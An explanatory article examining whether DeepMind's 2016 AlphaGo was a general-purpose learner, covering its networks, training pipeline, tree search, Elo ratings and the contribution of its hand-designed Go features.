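# Why AlphaGo was not a general-purpose learner: hand-designed features, tree search and human games in the 2016 Go system

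## What was AlphaGo, and what would make it a general-purpose learner?

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, developed it. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional player at the full-sized game without a handicap, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. Many researchers had thought such results were at least a decade away.

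DeepMind presented AlphaGo as a product of general-purpose learning methods, but the program also used input features designed for Go, a hand-programmed lookahead search, and neural networks that were first trained to imitate human games. DeepMind later built versions without some of these parts. Those versions, along with its published tests of AlphaGo with parts switched off, provide evidence of how much these parts contributed.

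### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move, but the opponent can capture them. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole chain comes off the board. The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese rules, which applied in AlphaGo's matches, a player scores the points that their stones occupy or surround.

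An eye is an empty point that a group of stones encloses. A group with one eye can die, because the opponent can surround it and then play in the eye, its last liberty. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. Much of the fighting in Go is over whether a group will get a second eye.

A ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly reduces a chain to one liberty and the defender extends it to gain a second, forming a zigzag across the board. If the chase reaches the edge, the chain is captured. If one of the defender's stones already stands in the path, the chain escapes and the attacker's position is left with many weaknesses. Human players therefore learn early that the right move in one corner can depend on a single stone in the opposite corner, many moves away.

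Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points, called komi. In AlphaGo's games komi was 7.5, and the half point prevents draws. When players are unequal, the weaker one may place several handicap stones before play begins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, reports a harder test in which AlphaGo's opponents received four handicap stones. AlphaGo still won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen, the strongest commercial programs of the time. Players normally drop komi in handicap games, but DeepMind's team kept it at 7.5 because they had trained part of AlphaGo specifically for that komi.

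Go's rules fit on a page, but the game is too large to work out in full. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible lines of play. Chess, with about 35 moves per position and 80 per game, has some 10^123 lines, also far too many to search in full, yet a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. The number of lines therefore can't be the whole reason Go took longer. Chess programs look a limited distance ahead and then score the resulting position, and counting the pieces gives a rough score. In Go, all stones are alike and a single point can determine whether a large group is alive or dead, and many researchers believed that no workable scoring function was within reach.

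Silver and colleagues describe two ways to cut the search down. A program can stop early and estimate who is winning, which reduces the depth, or it can consider only plausible moves, which reduces the breadth. AlphaGo used neural networks to do both.

### Networks and learning

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations whose result depends on many adjustable values, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights to bring the outputs closer to what the designers want. AlphaGo's policy network takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move, while its value network estimates who will win from that position. AlphaGo uses both networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by repeated simulation, growing a tree of possible continuations and spending most of the computation on the promising ones.

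In supervised learning, a network trains on examples with known answers. For AlphaGo, these were positions paired with the move a human had played. In reinforcement learning, the program tries things without being given answers and receives a reward, here for winning the game. Training then makes the choices that led to reward more likely. The games can come from self-play, in which the program plays against itself or its own earlier versions. AlphaGo's policy network used supervised learning first, then reinforcement learning through self-play.

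### Four programs under one name

People use the name "AlphaGo" for several different programs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) gave them separate names and rated them all on one scale.

| Version | Date | Main results | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | 176 graphics processors, many machines | 3,144 |
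| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 48 of Google's neural-network chips (TPUs), many machines | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online | 4 TPUs, one machine | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs, one machine | 5,185 |

Fan Hui was the reigning European champion and a second-dan professional, on a scale that runs to nine. He also played five informal games against AlphaGo with less thinking time and won two of them, but both sides had agreed beforehand to count only the formal games. Lee Sedol, a ninth-dan professional with 18 international titles, won the fourth game of his match. AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Its smaller network beat AlphaGo Lee after three days of training, and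 its larger one beat AlphaGo Master after forty.

DeepMind made its claim about general-purpose methods in January 2016, when it had published results only for AlphaGo Fan. AlphaGo Zero's results almost two years later are evidence about what was possible, but not about how AlphaGo Fan worked.

### Reading the ratings

The figures in the last column are on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected share of wins is

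p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 115 points gives the higher-rated player about a 66% chance, and a gap of 230 points gives 79%. Each additional 400 points multiplies that player's odds of winning by ten.

In their 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues print the formula with the exponential function, which uses e (about 2.718) instead of the 10 above. That version gives 64% for a 230-point gap, but the paper gives 79%, which matches base 10. The printed formula is therefore evidently a mistake, and the AlphaGo Zero paper repeats it.

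The predictions are fairly accurate where there are games to compare them with. In the 2016 tournament, the multi-machine version of AlphaGo was rated 250 points above the single-machine version, which predicts 81% wins, and it won 77%. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, which predicts 87% wins, and it won 89 of 100 games, though at a much slower pace of play than in the games used to calculate the ratings.

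The rating gap between two versions of AlphaGo is a good guide to how they would fare against each other, but a weaker guide to how much better one would do than the other against a person. Ratings based on games between related programs come out unrealistically high, so DeepMind's team tied the scale to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 and added the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

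### Three things "general-purpose learner" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different properties, and a program can have one without the others.

A *general method* is a learning procedure that works on many tasks without being redesigned for each. The fewer things its designers would have to replace before it could learn another task, the more general it is. The things they would have to replace are domain knowledge, which is information about a particular task that the program gets from its designers instead of learning.

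A *general system* is a single trained program that can do many different tasks. AlphaGo was not one. Its policy network could only assign probabilities to the points of a Go board, so it could not represent a chess move.

AlphaGo was also not an *efficient learner*, one that becomes good at a new task from little experience. Its policy network trained on positions from 160,000 human games, which is far more than a professional sees in a lifetime, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. Its value network then needed positions from about 30 million games of self-play.

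So two of the three questions have quick answers, and they are not the ones that DeepMind's claim was about.

### What DeepMind claimed

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind made the Fan Hui match public, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published an announcement titled *AlphaGo*. Hassabis (2016) wrote that the most significant thing about the program was that it "isn't just an 'expert' system built with hand-crafted rules" and had used general machine learning techniques to work out for itself how to win. An expert system is an older kind of program, in which developers interview a specialist and write down what they learn as hundreds of explicit rules. Because AlphaGo's methods were general-purpose, Hassabis hoped they would one day help with problems such as climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases.

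This claim is about a general method. Hassabis did not suggest that AlphaGo itself could model the climate, so the objection that it couldn't play chess does not address his claim. Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) describes the program in the same terms, saying the Lee Sedol match signalled that "we now had the techniques" to start on real scientific problems.

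Silver and colleagues make a narrower claim in the paper. They contrast AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and relied on a handcrafted function to score positions. AlphaGo's neural networks, they write, learned from gameplay "purely through general-purpose supervised and reinforcement learning methods". This describes how the networks were trained, but not what information they received about each position or how the search turned their outputs into moves. The claim can therefore be true even if AlphaGo as a whole owed a great deal to engineering for Go.

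Hassabis set a stricter standard a month later, in a lecture at Oxford on 24 February 2016. In the recording published by the University of Oxford (2016), he said DeepMind aimed to build "general purpose learning algorithms". According to the transcript in Metacast's *Strachey Lecture*, he defined these as algorithms that learn automatically from raw inputs and are "not pre-programmed or handcrafted in any way", with "the same system or same set of algorithms" working out of the box across a wide range of tasks. Using the same system would require a general system, while using the same set of algorithms would require only a general method, which is easier to achieve. Even by the easier standard, AlphaGo would have to learn from raw inputs and have nothing handcrafted, two requirements that were not explicit in the January announcement.

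### The Atari learner

DeepMind already had a program that came much closer to this definition. Its deep Q-network, published in 2015, learned to play 49 video games for the Atari 2600 console. The network received only the screen pixels and the score. It estimated the future score for each possible joystick action, and the program generally took the action with the highest estimate, without any tree search. DeepMind used the same algorithm, network design and training settings for all 49 games, and the program's overall performance was comparable to that of a professional games tester. But each game needed its own training run, so this general method produced 49 separately trained networks rather than one general system.

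According to a popular account, AlphaGo was this same program applied to a new game. The consultancy Cutter wrote in an article that DeepMind "simply repurposed the Atari software package", and concluded that AlphaGo was not a specially developed Go program. Scientific American made the weaker claim that AlphaGo used the "same powerful reinforcement-learning algorithm" as the Atari learner.

AlphaGo and the Atari learner both use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a grid, and Silver and colleagues write that their architecture resembles the ones that had worked for image recognition and Atari. Both programs also learn from reward, but with different algorithms. The Atari learner used Q-learning, which updates the estimated value of each action as the game goes on. AlphaGo's policy network used REINFORCE, which makes the winner's moves more probable and the loser's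 less probable after a game is over. Before this stage, the network had already trained for about three weeks on human moves, which the Atari learner did not do.

AlphaGo's policy network received 48 feature planes, rather than the picture of the board with the stones on it that Cutter describes. Each plane was a 19 by 19 grid of numbers that gave one fact about every point, such as the number of liberties a chain would have after a move or whether a ladder would succeed. The program that played Fan Hui used tree search to choose its moves and kept searching while he was thinking about his, though the article says AlphaGo used it "only occasionally".

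## How did the 2016 system learn and choose its moves?

DeepMind's team trained AlphaGo in four stages, two using human moves and two using self-play. None of the stages involved lookahead, and the finished program used tree search only when it played a game. Silver and colleagues published this design in full for AlphaGo Fan, and AlphaGo Lee followed the same design with a few important changes.

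### The supervised policy network

The first stage trained the policy network to predict the move a strong human would play from the 48 feature planes. It learned from 28.4 million positions from an online Go server.

The network has 13 layers. Each of the first 12 applies filters, which are small grids of weights, at every point of the board. The network multiplies the numbers under a filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and changes any negative total to zero. Filters cover 5 by 5 points in the first layer and 3 by 3 in the next eleven. The version that played Fan Hui had 192 filters in each of these 12 layers.

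Each layer works on the output of the one before, so information spreads outwards across the board. By the twelfth layer, the numbers at a point depend on stones up to 13 lines away in every direction. That covers most of the board, but a ladder can run farther. Two of the 48 planes, however, already gave the outcomes of ladders. The last layer reduces the 192 numbers at each point to a single score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

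Training changed the weights by this rule:

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂σ

Here σ stands for the network's weights, s for the position, a for the human's move and p(a | s) for the probability that the network gives that move. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each step changes every weight slightly in the direction that makes the human's move more probable, with larger changes to the weights that affect that probability more. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the other moves become less probable overall. The rule does not depend on who won the game, so the network learned from the losers' moves in the same way as from the winners'.

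Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors and ran for 340 million steps of 16 positions each. DeepMind's team then tested how often the network's first choice matched the human's move in positions it had not trained on. Their best result was 57.0%, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other research group.

The network that played Fan Hui was slightly less accurate, at 55.4%, because it had to be fast. The 57.0% result came from a larger network that averaged its outputs over all eight rotations and reflections of each position, which took more than ten times as long. This slower network won 69% of the games when both networks played their top-rated moves without search. But it won only 5% when each guided AlphaGo's search with the same time per move, because its search could examine far fewer positions.

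### The fast rollout policy

A rollout needed a few hundred moves quickly, and the policy network took about 3 milliseconds to choose each one. AlphaGo therefore also used a much simpler policy that chose a move in 2 microseconds, 1,500 times as fast.

The rollout policy uses a long list of weighted patterns instead of a deep network. For each candidate move, it checks which patterns match the stones around that move and around the opponent's last move, and adds up their weights. It then converts the totals into probabilities. Programmers chose the kinds of pattern, while the weights came from training on 8 million positions from human games played on another server, using the same rule as for the policy network.

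This policy predicted the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it could play about 1,000 complete games per second on each processor thread, starting from an empty board. One such game is poor evidence about a position, but the average result of many is better. Go programs had relied on such averages for years before AlphaGo.

### The reinforcement-learning policy network

A network that imitates people learns to play the moves they are likely to make, which don't always win. DeepMind's team then copied the supervised network's weights into a new network and trained it to win.

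The new network played against earlier versions of itself. The team added its current weights to a pool of opponents after every 500 batches of games, and each batch used an opponent drawn at random from that pool. Playing only against the latest version could have taught the network to exploit one opponent's habits. Each game gave a result z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the program then went back over the moves and applied this rule to each:

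Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

This rule, the REINFORCE algorithm, is the supervised rule multiplied by the game's result, except that the weights are now called ρ and a is the network's own move instead of a human's. A win therefore raises the probability of every move the network played, and a loss lowers it.

This is a crude way to assign credit, because a blunder in a game that the network happened to win also becomes more likely. It works because good moves appear in wins more often than bad ones do, and the difference accumulates over many games. When the team ran the whole pipeline a second time, they replaced z with z − v(s), where v(s) is the value network's estimate of the result, and this gave a small improvement. With this change, a win from an already winning position changes the weights very little, while a win from a bad position changes them a lot.

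The training used 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million in total, and took one day on 50 graphics processors. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised network it had started from. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, even though it used no search and Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The head-to-head result is the better measure of what self-play added to AlphaGo's own network, and it is a large gain for one day of training. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) compares the 85% in passing with a score of 11% for AlphaGo's imitation network, which would mean that self-play turned a weak player into a strong one. But Silver and colleagues attribute the 11% to an earlier network that had learned only from human games.

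### The value network

The last stage trained the value network. Its estimate is a single number between −1 and +1, where +1 means that the player to move is certain to win, −1 that they are certain to lose, and 0 that the chances are even. The quantity it estimates is

v(s) = E[z | s, with moves by p_ρ]

E is the expected value, or average over many games, and p_ρ is the reinforcement-learning policy network. So v(s) is the average result if that network plays both sides from position s to the end. Perfect play would be a better standard, but nobody can calculate it for Go, and this network was the strongest policy available.

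The value network's layers are much like the policy network's. It has one extra input plane for the colour of the player to move, and its last layers combine the information from the whole board into one number. The rule for changing its weights, θ, is

Δθ ∝ (z − v_θ(s)) × ∂v_θ(s) / ∂θ

The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the actual result and the network's estimate. Training moves the estimate toward the actual result, and larger errors lead to larger changes.

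The team first trained the network on complete human games. It memorised those games instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on positions from the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

The team solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and keeping only one position from each. For every game, the program picked a random number U between 1 and 450. The supervised policy network played the first U − 1 moves, the program made one random legal move, and the reinforcement-learning network then played both sides to the end. The position just after the random move went into the training set along with the game's final result. The supervised network's play and the random move varied the positions. Because the stronger reinforcement-learning network finished each game,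 the results were a fair sample of what v(s) is supposed to measure. The errors were now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer memorising much.

Training on these positions took a week on 50 graphics processors. A single estimate from the finished network was almost as accurate as playing out games with the reinforcement-learning network and averaging the results, but needed 15,000 times less computation.

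Training the three deep networks took about 29 days in total, and about 21 of those went to predicting human moves.

### One simulation of the search

In AlphaGo's search tree, the current position is the root, and each branch is a move that leads to the next position. For every branch, the program stores three numbers. The prior, P, is the probability the policy network assigns to the move. The visit count, N, is the number of simulations that have taken the branch, and Q is the average result of those simulations. Each simulation has four steps: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

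**Selection.** The simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each position it takes the move a with the highest total of Q and a bonus, u:

a = argmax (Q(s, a) + u(s, a))

u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √ΣN / (1 + N(s, a))

"Argmax" means the move with the largest total. ΣN is the combined number of visits to all moves from position s, and c is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. AlphaGo Fan used c = 5.

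The bonus is large for a move with a high prior and shrinks as the search visits that move more often. It grows slowly for moves the search passes over, because ΣN keeps rising. Early on, the bonus mostly determines the choice, so the search favors moves to which the policy network gives a high probability. After many visits, the bonus is small and the choice depends mainly on Q, the results so far.

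**Expansion.** Once about 40 simulations have played a move that leads out of the tree, the program adds the resulting position to the tree. It adjusts this threshold so that the graphics processors can keep up with the new positions. The supervised policy network evaluates each new position once, and its probabilities become the priors for the moves from there. The network is slow compared with the rest of the search, so until its result arrives, the program uses rough priors from a policy similar to the rollout policy but with more patterns.

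The priors come from the supervised network, even though the reinforcement-learning network beat it in more than four out of five games. Silver and colleagues tried both and found that AlphaGo played better with the supervised one. They suggest that humans choose a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best move. A search benefits from several good candidates to compare. The value network, however, worked better when trained on the reinforcement-learning network's games.

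The policy network trained through self-play contributed only training data for the value network. During the match against Fan Hui, the search used move suggestions from a different policy network, which was trained entirely on human games.

**Evaluation.** The program evaluates the position at the edge of the tree in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, v, and the rollout policy plays the game out to the end, which gives a result, z, of +1 or −1. The program combines them:

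V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

The constant λ sets the weight of the rollout. AlphaGo Fan used λ = 0.5, which makes V a simple average of the value network's estimate and the rollout result. If the value network gives +0.2, V is 0.6 when the rollout is a win and −0.4 when it is a loss.

The value network estimates how the game would end if strong players finished it, but this estimate can be wrong. A rollout ends in a position that the program can score exactly, but the moves leading to it are weak. To make rollouts a little stronger, the program stores moves from the search tree with the pattern of stones around them, and usually repeats a stored move when the same pattern comes up in a rollout.

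**Backup.** The program goes back up the path that the simulation took. For every move on it, the program adds 1 to N and recalculates Q as the average of all the evaluations that have passed through that move:

Q(s, a) = (1 / N(s, a)) × ΣV

A position that is good for one player is bad for the other, so the program counts each evaluation from the point of view of the player who chose the move.

AlphaGo ran many simulations at once. On a single machine, AlphaGo Fan used 40 search threads, with 48 ordinary processors for the tree and the rollouts and 8 graphics processors for the networks. Because the threads used the same numbers, they would all have followed the same line of play without some adjustment. The program therefore temporarily counted three losses against each move a thread was exploring, making the other threads more likely to explore different moves, and removed those losses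 when the simulation ended. In the version that beat Fan Hui, one machine held the whole tree and sent positions to 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors for evaluation.

### A worked example

Suppose the search has made 100 visits to the moves from a position. The table shows three of those moves. The square root of 100 is 10 and c is 5, so the bonus for each move is 50 × P / (1 + N).

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average result Q | Bonus u | Score Q + u |
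|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.05 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The other 36 visits went to moves with scores below 0.65, so the next simulation takes B. The policy network gave A eight times the probability of B, but B now scores higher because it has had only four visits to A's 60 and its results so far are slightly better.

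Suppose the simulation of B goes badly. The value network gives the new position +0.30, but the rollout ends in a loss, so V is 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.35. B's average falls from 0.15 to 0.05 and its visit count rises to 5. Its score is now 0.47, still above A's 0.43, so the search selects B again. If the bad results continue, B's score will soon drop below A's.

When the time for a move runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. The announcement by Hassabis describes it as the move "most successful in simulation", which would more naturally mean the one with the highest Q. These are different moves in the table. B has the higher average, but over only four visits, so one lucky rollout can change it a lot. A's average, over 60 visits, is much harder to distort. If B really is better, further simulations will keep returning to it until its visit count overtakes A's. AlphaGo allows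 time for this by extending the search when the most visited move and the one with the highest Q differ.

After the opponent replies, AlphaGo keeps the part of the tree that is still relevant and discards the rest. It resigns if even its best move has a Q below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

### How the prior limits the search

Move C in the example has not been visited yet. If the best move's Q stays at 0.15, the search cannot choose C until the position has had more than 900 visits, because 5 × 0.001 × √900 is 0.15. C might be the best move on the board, but the search cannot detect that until it tries C.

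This matters less at the root, where visits add up quickly. The most famous move of the Lee Sedol match, AlphaGo's 37th in the second game, is an example. Dean writes that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, and that the figure came from the imitation network. With a prior of 0.0001 and the settings in the example, the position would need more than 90,000 visits before the search first tried the move. But 40 threads, each playing about 1,000 rollouts a second, can reach that total in a few seconds. AlphaGo Lee ran on faster hardware and may have used other settings, but the arithmetic shows how a search can choose a move to which its policy network gave a very low probability.

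Deeper in the tree, most positions get far fewer visits, so the prior determines whether the search examines a move at all. The search can miss a strong reply by the opponent because the policy network gave it a tiny probability. This selectivity also kept the computation manageable. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

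### What AlphaGo learned and what people programmed

The training rules contain nothing about Go and would work equally well for any task with positions, moves and results. Some other parts of the system are specific to Go.

| Part | Learned in training | Written or chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Weights, from human moves | 48 input planes, arrangement of layers |
| Value network | Weights, from self-play results | 49 input planes, arrangement of layers, method for generating positions |
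| Rollout policy | A weight for each pattern | Types of pattern, reuse of moves from the search |
| Tree search | Nothing | Rules of Go, selection formula, constants, backup, choice of the final move |

The search depends on the rules of Go at every step. To follow a line of play, the program has to work out the exact position after each move, including any captures, and to finish a rollout it has to score the board. Programmers supplied the rules for both. They also decided when AlphaGo should resign and had it spend most of its time on the middle of the game.

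In some respects, however, AlphaGo had less built-in Go knowledge than its rivals. It had no book of opening moves, and its rollout policy contained less handcrafted knowledge than those of other leading programs. It also left out a common shortcut that credits a move with the results of simulations in which it was played later. The shortcut no longer seemed to help when the policy network provided priors.

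Few of AlphaGo's components were new. Pachi and other Go programs already used Monte Carlo tree search, and REINFORCE dates from 1992. Dean describes AlphaGo as a combination of existing methods "at a very large scale and with a lot of careful engineering". Its main novelty was using deep networks inside the search.

In AlphaGo Fan, the networks guided the search, but the search results were never used to train them. Their weights stayed the same during a game, however deeply the program analysed a position.

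### What changed for Lee Sedol

According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, AlphaGo Lee's value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself with search, instead of games between raw policy networks. The results in the training data therefore came from much stronger play, and the value network learned to estimate how the full program would do from a position. The team repeated the procedure several times. A better value network made the search stronger, and the stronger search produced better games for training the next value network. Silver and colleagues call this "an initial step" towards AlphaGo Zero's method, which trains the policy on the results of the search as well.

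The networks were also larger, with 256 filters per layer instead of 192, and they trained for longer. Larger networks take more time to evaluate each position, which would normally leave time for fewer simulations. AlphaGo Lee compensated by running on 48 of Google's TPUs instead of graphics processors. In *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, Google engineer Norm Jouppi (2016) writes that these chips use less precise arithmetic, so they need fewer transistors for each operation and can perform more operations per second. He says the chips let AlphaGo "look farther ahead between moves".

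AlphaGo Lee's rating was 595 points higher than AlphaGo Fan's. The new training data, larger networks and faster chips were all introduced together, so we can't tell from this difference how much each contributed.

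## How much did the hand-designed features contribute?

AlphaGo's designers supplied knowledge of Go in three main places: the planes that describe the board to the networks, the patterns that guide the rollouts, and the handling of rotated and reflected positions. DeepMind tested how much the planes mattered by training policy networks on fewer of them. AlphaGo was about 115 Elo points weaker with a network that received only the stones and the recent moves, which is less than half the 250-point gap between its single-machine and multi-machine versions. The test left the other hand-designed parts in place, so all of them together may have contributed more.

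### The 48 feature planes

| Feature | Planes | Fact given about each point |
|---|---|---|
| Stone colour | 3 | Own stone, opponent's stone or empty |
| Ones | 1 | Always 1 |
| Turns since | 8 | How many turns ago a player moved there |
| Liberties | 8 | Liberties of the chain there |
| Capture size | 8 | How many opposing stones a move there would capture |
| Self-atari size | 8 | How many of the player's own stones a move there would expose to capture |
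| Liberties after move | 8 | Liberties of the player's chain after a move there |
| Ladder capture | 1 | Whether a move there captures a chain in a ladder |
| Ladder escape | 1 | Whether a move there escapes from a ladder |
| Sensibleness | 1 | Whether a move there is legal and does not fill the player's own eye |
| Zeros | 1 | Always 0 |

The value network needed its extra plane, for the colour of the player to move, because only White receives komi.

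The first 12 planes are close to a plain picture of the game, showing where the stones are and when they were played. The recent moves matter because Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier position, and the current stones don't show which moves would do that. The plane of ones probably helps the network detect the edge of the board. The network surrounds the board with zeros so that its filters can cover the outermost points, and a 1 on every real point distinguishes the board from this padding. The plane of zeros has no effect, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero.

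The other 35 planes contain the results of calculations that DeepMind's programmers wrote. These results follow from the stones, the recent moves and the rules, so they add no new information about the game, but they save the network from having to learn the calculations.

AlphaGo encodes each number across eight planes rather than one. A chain with one liberty has a 1 in the first liberty plane, a chain with two has a 1 in the second, and the last plane covers eight or more. This makes it easy for the network to treat one liberty very differently from two. A chain with one liberty is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. A self-atari is a move that leaves the player's own stones in atari.

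Suppose three white stones form a chain whose last liberty is at point P, and it is Black's turn. The liberty planes mark the three stones as in atari, the capture planes mark P as a move that takes three stones, and the "liberties after move" planes show how safe Black's new stone would be. Because these inputs already encode how capturing works, the network only has to learn how much capturing three stones is worth in different situations.

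The two ladder planes take more calculation. To fill them in, the program runs a small search, separate from the Monte Carlo tree search, that plays out the chase until the chain is caught or gets away. This takes little computation because both players have very few reasonable moves in a ladder. The search also covers ladders that run beyond the 13 lines within which AlphaGo Fan's policy network can take stones into account.

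The sensibleness plane marks moves that are legal and do not fill the player's own eyes. The second condition is strategic advice, since the rules allow players to fill their own eyes, but doing so can kill a group that was permanently safe. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues write that all previous programs excluded such moves.

### Patterns, stored replies and symmetry

The rollout policy used no planes. It had 109,747 yes-or-no features, each with its own learned weight. Most of them describe small arrangements of stones:

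- 69,338 features each match one pattern in the 3 by 3 square around the candidate move.
- 32,207 each match one pattern in a 12-point diamond around the opponent's last move.
- 8,192 concern nakade, a move inside an opponent's enclosed space that stops the opponent from dividing it into two eyes.
- The remaining ten check whether the move saves stones from atari, whether it is next to the last move, and whether it matches any of the diamond patterns.

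The patterns recorded the colour of each stone and whether its chain had one, two, or three or more liberties. The policy that supplied temporary priors during the search had another 32,242 features, most of them diamond-shaped patterns around the candidate move.

The rollout policy was less hand-made than its total number of features suggests, because training determined the weights. Silver and colleagues describe only "a small number" of the features as handcrafted, and say that these encode common-sense Go rules. But people designed the policy to look only at a few points around a move. That design makes sense for Go, where many good moves answer a local threat, but would make little sense in most other games.

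The stored replies in the rollouts also rely on local patterns, because the program matches only the 3 by 3 areas around a move and its reply. This method extended the existing last-good-reply heuristic.

DeepMind's team also used a simpler kind of knowledge, the symmetry of the Go board. A position has the same value after any of eight rotations and reflections, so they trained the policy network on all eight versions of each human position. During a game, the program picked one of the eight at random for each evaluation, and the search averaged out the differences over many evaluations without extra computation. Averaging over all eight versions every time, as the slow network with 57.0% accuracy did, added only 1.1 percentage points to its move prediction accuracy. Chess doesn't have this symmetry, because pawns only move forwards.

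AlphaGo also left out several techniques that other Go programs used. It had no opening book and did not use all-moves-as-first, which credits moves played later in a simulation. It did not use progressive widening, which limits the search to a few moves at first and adds more as visits increase. Nor did it use dynamic komi, which changes the komi during a game so that a program that is far ahead or behind can still distinguish good moves from bad ones.

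AlphaGo left out an opening book and dynamic komi, which contain knowledge of Go. It also left out all-moves-as-first and progressive widening, which are search techniques that can work elsewhere. These omissions therefore made AlphaGo simpler but only somewhat less specific to Go. Its priors already largely served the purpose of progressive widening by keeping the search on a few promising moves.

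### What happened with fewer planes

Silver and colleagues trained policy networks on the first 4, 12 or 20 planes in the table above and compared them with the network that used all 48. Each network had 192 filters per layer, as in the match against Fan Hui, and evaluated each position in one orientation at a time. The win rates below are against the 48-plane network.

| Planes | What the network received | Human moves predicted | Wins without search | Wins in AlphaGo's search | Elo change with search |
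|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Everything | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20 | Stones, recent moves, liberties | 54.7% | 38% | 40% | −70 |
| 12 | Stones, recent moves | 54.7% | 30% | 34% | −115 |
| 4 | Stones | 47.6% | 25% | 15% | −300 |

The last column comes from turning the Elo formula around. A player who wins a share p of its games is weaker by

d = 400 × log₁₀((1 − p) / p)

For the 12-plane network, (1 − p) / p is 0.66 / 0.34, or 1.94, which gives 115 points.

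Most of the 300-point loss in the last row comes from removing the recent moves, which are part of the game record and need no Go expertise. Without them, move prediction accuracy fell by 7.1 percentage points, probably because people often reply near the opponent's last move. The 12-plane row is the fairest measure of hand-made knowledge, since that network had the raw record but none of the calculated facts.

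These figures are rough, because Silver and colleagues don't give the number of games or a margin of error. If the 34% came from 100 games, the true loss could be between about 45 and 185 points. The order of the rows is more reliable, because the same order appeared when the team repeated the comparison with networks that averaged over all eight versions of each position. Without search, these networks won 24%, 32% and 42% of their games with 4, 12 and 20 planes.

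The liberty planes had almost no effect on move prediction but clearly improved play. With 20 planes instead of 12, the network's accuracy stayed at 54.7%, but its win rate without search rose from 30% to 38%. One possible reason is that miscounting liberties is rare but can lose a large group, and a network that does this once in a hundred moves still predicts human moves well.

In the main text of their paper, Silver and colleagues report 57.0% accuracy with all the planes and 55.7% with only the board position and recent moves. This suggests a benefit of 1.3 percentage points, but the network with all the planes also had more filters per layer, 256 instead of 192. Among the networks that evaluated one version of the position at a time, going from 192 to 256 filters added 0.5 points. With the same number of filters, the extra 36 planes added 0.7 points.

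Losing 115 Elo points would probably not have changed the result of the match with Fan Hui, because the version that played him was rated 236 Elo points above him. But the match was short, at five games, and AlphaGo won the first game by only 2.5 points.

The test has three limits. It changed only the policy network's inputs, while the value network presumably still had all 49 of its planes and the rollouts still had their patterns. It removed the ladder planes together with 26 others, so we can't tell how much the ladder planes contributed. It also used only one network size and training method, and a larger network might have learned more of the missing calculations by itself.

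### "Directly from the rules" or "handcrafted"?

In 2016, Silver and colleagues wrote that the features of the two networks "come directly from the raw representation of the game rules", apart from one simple tactical feature, the ladder search. In 2017, when they had a program that did not use these features, they called the features "handcrafted".

The 2016 description is accurate for liberties, captures and legal moves, all of which a program must track to play by the rules. It is less accurate for some other planes, such as self-atari, which the rules don't mention. Someone had to decide that the number of stones at risk was worth calculating in advance. The description also counts sensibleness as legality, although the advice not to fill one's own eyes is not a rule. Sensibleness is therefore a second tactical feature, though the paper doesn't list it as one.

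"Handcrafted" is correct too, because people chose the features and programmed the calculations. Deep Blue's scoring function was also handcrafted, but there people decided what made a chess position good. AlphaGo's planes contain very little of that kind of judgement. They don't show which groups will live, who controls which area or who is winning, so the networks had to learn this.

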